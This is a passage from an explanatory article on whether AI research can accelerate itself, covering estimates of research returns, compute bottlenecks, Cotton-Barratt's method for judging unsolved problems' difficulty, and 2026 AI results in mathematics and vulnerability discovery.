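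A simple correction counts only labour's contribution. If labour accounts for a third of research input and compute for the rest, doubling the AI workforce raises total input by only 26%, and the r that matters for the loop is a third of the original. Ho and Whitfill's estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Even the 2.1 implied by Ho's estimate of training efficiency falls to 0.7, the r of the slowing loop in the table.

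The correction assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the first, researchers can make up for a lack of compute. In the second, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, more researchers hardly help without more compute.

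More efficient software wouldn't automatically solve the problem. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a more powerful model with the same chips. If experiments are informative only at a fixed fraction of that model's size, the company still can't run more of them than before.

Whether AI research speeds up or stalls depends partly on how well small experiments predict large results. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute. But some of the largest known gains appear only at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats this as a compute bottleneck that several earlier analyses ignored.

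A shortage of compute can also limit the speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows that, under a common economic formula with a plausible parameter value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. However, this limit depends on how many researchers the calculation starts with. If a laboratory had the same chips but only one researcher, the same formula would imply that no number of added colleagues could make progress more than 30 times as fast. The formula probably doesn't hold at either extreme, whether for a single researcher or an unlimited number.

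Forethought's first report estimates r at roughly 1 to 4, including gains that the efficiency figures miss, such as better capabilities. Its best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stays fixed.

### Work that can't be done in parallel

Some research steps have to happen in sequence, so a million researchers can't finish a year's work in a few minutes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing AI workforce would first take on the work easiest to divide. Eventually extra researchers would have almost nothing useful to do until the next experiment finished.

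The formula behind r leaves this out. Economists developed it for economies and industries that grow by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately.

The longest wait is usually for a training run, which can take three months or more. Forethought expects companies to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten these runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish a run in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much compute. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, without retraining it from scratch. Neither approach has been tested when progress is many times faster than today's.

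Choosing what to work on may be another constraint. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to find it harder to come up with research ideas than to carry them out. Two interviewees thought that producing ideas would be easy but recognising the good ones would be hard. Compute also came up as a limit in 11 interviews.

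### More researchers or better ones?

The standard formula represents the AI workforce as a single number, which implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

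Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on a given number of chips, from capability, which determines the share of research tasks AI can do, with people doing the rest. With Tadepalli's value for how easily tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour makes research at most 6 times as productive if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. Better capability raises this limit, but the AI workforce also has to grow for research to reach it.

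Progress accelerates in this model only if r is above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates r for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Using the growth of METR's time horizon, Tadepalli estimates r for capability at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations that drew values from the likely ranges.

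The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency produced an acceleration, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. But the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so the 49% is probably too high if there are serious shortages of compute for experiments and training.

### What laboratories measured in 2026

Companies can now observe part of the feedback directly. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people giving it only broad oversight, and that by August its share had reached 26%. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Tadepalli's formula, which accounts for people moving to the remaining tasks, gives at most 2.2 times as fast if AI's share of tasks is also 26%.

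The effect looks much larger by other measures. Code output per person at Anthropic had reached eight times its earlier level by 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about the company's figures. But research progress doesn't grow in proportion to code output, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. AI may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

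Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and is rising. Over a gain of 16.6 points, about a year's progress at the recent rate, the required 15% per point would make research ten times as productive, while 9% per point would make it only about four times as productive.

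The comparison suggests that the loop is about 60% as strong as it needs to be. This rough calculation depends on engineers judging their own productivity correctly. In a note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft (METR, 2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

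Crossing the 15% mark might also bring only a temporary spurt. Suppose two steps in training each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Spurts seem most likely in work where AI can easily check its results, such as making existing models run faster.

Laboratories could settle some of these questions with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much compute any company uses to run AI systems that do research, which would grow fastest if AI began to speed up its own development. Reliable figures for the compute used to train leading models have also been scarce since 2024, so outsiders can't measure efficiency well for the period when AI began doing much of the research.

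## Can past effort tell us how hard an unsolved problem is?

Researchers can estimate the returns to research effort only in a field that has already produced measurable gains. A problem such as fusion power or a mathematical conjecture has no such record. Until somebody solves it, researchers can often measure only how much work has gone into it without success.

### Spreading belief over powers of ten

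In 2014, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out how much we can learn about a problem's difficulty from the effort already put into it. He assumes that researchers solve a problem as soon as they have put in a threshold amount of resources, D. For many problems, nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range of effort, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, seems more than 30% likely to contain D. The Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, passes the test, but giving every child a laptop doesn't, because a planner could estimate the cost fairly well.

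Someone that uncertain has little reason to favour one tenfold range over the next. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of the effort, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance that researchers succeed before they have spent z is then

chance = ln(z / x) / ln(y / x)

If x is 1 researcher-year and y is a million, there are six tenfold ranges, and each has a one-in-six chance of containing D.

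Now suppose 1,000 researcher-years have produced no solution. That rules out the three lower ranges, so each of the three upper ones becomes twice as likely. The chance of success from raising the total effort from z to a larger amount z′ is now

chance = ln(z′ / z) / ln(y / z)

Doubling the effort to 2,000 researcher-years gives ln 2 / ln 1,000 = 0.693 / 6.908, or about 10%. This result still depends on the upper limit, but no longer on the lower one.

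| Most effort the problem could plausibly take (researcher-years) | Chance that a second 1,000 researcher-years will solve it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 15% |
| 1 million | 10% |
| 1 billion | 5% |
| 1 trillion | 3% |

Raising the upper limit from a million to a billion only halves the chance. The limit matters most when it is close to the effort already spent, and an optimistic researcher is likely to set it there.

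When the chance of success is steady for each doubling of effort, the chance for each additional researcher-year falls as work accumulates. The next researcher-year has a chance of 1 / (z × ln(y / z)), which is about 1 in 6,900 after 1,000 researcher-years of failure and 1 in 46,000 after 10,000. A field that has failed for fifty years with a constant number of researchers would need another fifty years to double its total effort.

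An alternative is the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on difficulty. Under it, each doubling of effort has the same chance of success however many earlier ones have failed. A parameter, α, sets how quickly very high difficulties become unlikely, and a value of about 0.15 gives the same 10% chance per doubling. Cotton-Barratt thinks people will find an upper limit easier to judge than α.

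### Where the method can go wrong

Both versions assume that the problem has a solution. Suppose instead that we start with a 50% chance that it does, and keep the range of 1 to a million researcher-years. If the problem is solvable, the first 1,000 researcher-years had a 50% chance of solving it. Their failure therefore lowers the probability that it is solvable from one in two to one in three. The chance that the next doubling of effort solves it is then about 3%, rather than the 10% we would get by assuming that a solution exists.

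People also often know something about a problem's structure. If part of the job is routine work that will take 1,000 researcher-years, solving the problem will take at least that much effort. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 researcher-years, the difficulty can't be higher than that, and we should assign much of the probability to exactly that figure.

Partial progress is harder to use to judge how hard a problem is because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, one sub-question can account for almost all of the difficulty. Researchers who have answered nine of ten sub-questions may therefore still be far from finished.

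He also acknowledges that researcher-years aren't uniform, though he didn't expect this to change the results much. That was reasonable when all the researchers were human, but treating researcher-years as uniform becomes a much bigger weakness if non-human researchers take over the problem.

### From one problem to a whole field

Some problems in a field will turn out to be far easier than others. If a field has 100 problems in each tenfold range of difficulty, and researchers solve the easiest first, the first 100 will take about 400 researcher-years in total, the next 100 about 4,000, and the 100 after that about 40,000. The number of problems solved then rises with the logarithm of total effort, which Cotton-Barratt calls the law of logarithmic returns. If effort grows exponentially, researchers solve problems at a steady rate.

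The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed the same law in 1978, after noticing that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially. US drug approvals also fit the law, since they held steady for decades while spending rose sharply.

Cotton-Barratt suggests that chips may also follow the logarithmic law. If the number of useful ideas rises with the logarithm of effort, and each idea cuts cost by the same percentage, then costs follow an experience curve. Effort could therefore produce useful ideas in a similar way for drugs and chips, even though progress in drugs is measured by adding up new drugs and each chip improvement multiplies the gains from earlier ones.

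This is an attractive way to reconcile Moore's law with Eroom's law, but it explains little about speed because it describes the shape of the curve and not its steepness. Better seeds should multiply yields just as better designs multiply transistors, yet the returns to research effort were about 5 for chips and 0.14 for corn. Cotton-Barratt also expects the pattern to fail at the start of a field, when returns may be higher, and near the end, when they may be lower.

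### Davidson's forecast for AI

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied a closely related method to AI in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. He estimated how likely people were to build AI that could do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person, based mostly on how long they had tried and failed.

Davidson counted from 1956, when AI became a research field, and treated each year as a trial. He set the first trial's chance of success by looking at how often people had achieved other ambitious goals, including proofs of famous conjectures. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, then after n failed years the chance in the next year is 1 / (300 + n). By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the yearly chance was 1 in 364, and the chance of success by 2036 was about 4%.

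Counting calendar years ignores how fast the field was growing. When Davidson counted growth in research effort or computing power instead, the chance rose. His central estimate for 2036 was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

The estimate was designed to leave out almost everything known about how AI works and how well it performs. That made it a useful check on people who thought success by 2036 was either certain or absurd. It is less useful in 2026, when forecasters can look directly at the tasks AI systems complete.

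### A 57-year test: matrix multiplication

Researchers spent 57 years looking for the fastest way to multiply square matrices (tables of numbers). They now know the answer, so we can check what the record of their effort had shown about the problem's difficulty.

The ordinary method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.8074. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω (omega). It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries to fill in.

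The table combines the record kept by METR with the 2026 results.

| Date | Best known exponent | Distance above the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 0.557 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.126 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 0.121 |
| August 2026 | 2.37117 | 0.121 |
| Late September 2026 | 2.258 | 0.008 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 0 |

Google DeepMind set the August record, and OpenAI's AI-generated work produced the next two. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a type of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than another theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist.

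Before this, the best results had shown only that the number of multiplications must be at least a constant times n², such as 2.5n². A constant factor doesn't affect the exponent, so nobody had ruled out an exponent of 2.

### What the stall had shown

Between 1969 and 1990 the exponent fell about 170 times as fast as it did over the next 34 years. The slowdown had at least three possible explanations: the exponent might have been close to its limit, the methods might have run out, or further gains might have been possible but taken a great deal of effort.

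Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that, with a new record, an approach researchers had used for decades had reached its limit. But this did not show whether a different approach would do better.

Few people believed that the matrix multiplication exponent had reached its limit at 2.37117. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), writes that this was "too ugly a constant to be optimal". Many researchers expected the answer to be 2. Scott Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), recalls colleagues expressing extreme confidence in that figure. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument either way.

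The result disappointed both camps. Only about a third of the gap between the 2024 record and 2 could have been closed. The true value of 2.25 explains why nobody reached 2. Maier suggests that it also explains why the methods stalled near 2.37, but that is well above 2.25, so the limit can't be what stopped them.

The theorem covers methods built from arithmetic operations on whole entries. Gasarch notes that no such proof exists for circuits that work on individual bits, so the limit is still unsettled for some kinds of computer.

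Cotton-Barratt's method wouldn't have identified the limit either, but it would have estimated the chance of somebody settling the question. If effort is measured in calendar years, with 57 years of failure by 2026 and a maximum of 10,000, the chance of an answer that year was about 1 in 300. One event that unlikely doesn't discredit a method, but hundreds at once would be stronger evidence against it.

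### Hundreds of open problems at once

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing problems, including how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. The company put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that one unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced solutions or progress on 372 of them, or 9%.

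*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, where a single exception is enough to disprove a claim. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

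The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failure took as much computing as a success, each result cost about eleven times that amount with the failures included.

In November, Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic and OpenAI then separately proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day that month (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). That conjecture implies that some formulas are far harder to calculate than others that look very similar, and researchers had treated it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP.

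### Were the problems easy, or had the solver changed?

One explanation is that the problems were neglected. Mathematics has thousands of open problems and few people working on each, so a fast, tireless solver might find plenty that nobody had seriously attempted. OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said the August problems had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. That could mean people had tried hard and failed, or that they had given up.

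Neglect doesn't explain all the results. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, found several problems on OpenAI's list that he had worked hard on in the 1990s and early 2000s without success. They concern percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks. Leech and colleagues report that the solutions also cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, although AI systems produced that ranking.

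About 234 full solutions from 4,000 attempts is a success rate of 5.9%. Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a rough idea of how much the solver would need to have changed to produce that rate. The table shows how many human researcher-years each AI attempt would have to be worth, if no problem could take more than a million researcher-years.

| Human effort already spent on each problem | Value of one AI attempt |
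|---|---|
| 1 researcher-year | 1.2 researcher-years |
| 10 researcher-years | 10 researcher-years |
| 100 researcher-years | 72 researcher-years |

An AI attempt had to match little more than a year of one mathematician's work if the typical problem had been badly neglected, but most of another century of work if the problem had already absorbed a century. Even the lowest figure is a very large change, since an attempt took hours and earlier software could not have produced these proofs at all. So the solver had changed, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how neglected the problems were.

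OpenAI could help answer this question by publishing all 4,000 problems, including the ones its model failed to solve. If AI attempts work like extra human effort, success should be much rarer on problems that people had already worked on for a long time. If the model succeeds about as often on those as on the others, it is finding things that people tend to miss, and past human effort is a poor guide to what it will solve next.

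There is a little evidence that the model finds ideas that people have missed but can quickly understand. Rafael Pass soon gave an independent proof of OpenAI's October result on matrix multiplication, and other researchers extended it to every number system. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had written it up for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. People took only weeks to understand and rework an idea they had missed for decades. By contrast, the November proof is 111 pages long and has companion papers to support it.

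Better models may also explain why so many solutions came within a few months. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a mathematicians' social network, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get August's ten results. If the rumour is true, the success rate was 2%, compared with 9% in October, though the October problems may have been easier.

Saying that a problem was easier than we thought is partly the same as saying that a different solver tackled it, as with the disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi. A century of failure shows that a problem is hard for people using the methods they tried, but the 2026 results show that such failure can tell us little about how hard the problem is for anyone else.

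The change may be confined to mathematics. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complains that OpenAI didn't disclose its procedure. He thinks the results could be a step towards general intelligence, or could just make clever use of the fact that computers can check answers in mathematics.

### Where discovery has sped up

METR compared fields directly in August 2026, before most of these results. It collected public records of discoveries and looked for a change in pace around January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might start to show.

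The clearest change was in finding software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. The last column shows full-year figures for 2026 if each project's pace so far continues.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39, by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36, by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342, by 4 August | 2.8 times |
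| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927, by 11 August | 2.5 times |

These counts overstate the gain in important discoveries. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used also rose much more slowly than the number discovered.

Mathematics had probably sped up, but METR found this harder to measure. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, roughly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, though this doesn't measure the papers' value. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture.

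METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven optimisation records, including those for the Gurobi solver, the Stockfish chess engine, the nanoGPT training race and the matrix-multiplication exponent.

### Four explanations for the difference

METR suggests four possible reasons and doesn't choose between them.

People may have spent much more on looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic, for example, promised up to $100 million in credits for using its Mythos Preview model to find and fix them. Spending on older methods may also have risen because people feared what attackers could do with AI. This could explain why Firefox's count rose so much even though only 37 of its 342 flaws are credited to AI.

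How well AI does compared with people may also depend on the kind of discovery. A program can often confirm a vulnerability quickly by triggering it, which makes it easy to train AI to find vulnerabilities. But chess engines and the nanoGPT race also have quick tests, so easy checking can't be the whole reason for any such difference.

The third possibility is that progress in AI is faster than it looks, because companies have good reason to hide better ways of training models. Secrecy can't explain Stockfish, though, because its developers work in public.

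Finally, poor data could hide an acceleration. This may matter for mathematics, where METR had trouble establishing how quickly people used to solve problems. It is a weak explanation for why no acceleration is visible in optimisation, because Stockfish's rating and the matrix exponent are among METR's cleanest data.

The apparent return on extra effort probably also depends on what is measured. Software contains many undiscovered flaws, so ten times the effort might find nearly ten times as many. A record for a single quantity is more likely to have logarithmic returns, so ten times the effort may improve it only as much as the previous tenfold increase did. The same increase in AI effort could look dramatic in a chart of flaws found and be invisible in a chart of the record.

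### What the matrix result changes

In August METR said the matrix exponent showed "no sign of acceleration" and noted that every step so far had been a human proof. By early October the exponent had fallen 29 times as much as it did between 1990 and 2024.

The flat line was therefore not evidence that AI couldn't improve the record. Algorithms for textbook problems typically improve once or twice in their history, so a record of these improvements can't show a change of pace until the next one. Among METR's explanations, the result favours differences in what AI can do, since a better model can shrink those differences quickly. It gives less support to spending as an explanation if the result took close to the average three hours, but OpenAI hasn't published a time for each problem.

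But the exponent didn't fit well in METR's optimisation group, because lowering it requires a new proof, while Stockfish and Gurobi improve through many small changes and tests. Its sudden fall is better evidence that mathematics has sped up than that engineering has. Maier doesn't expect the fall to make practical computing faster. METR's records for chess engines and solvers end no later than August 2026, too early to show whether the models behind the autumn's proofs can also speed up that kind of work.
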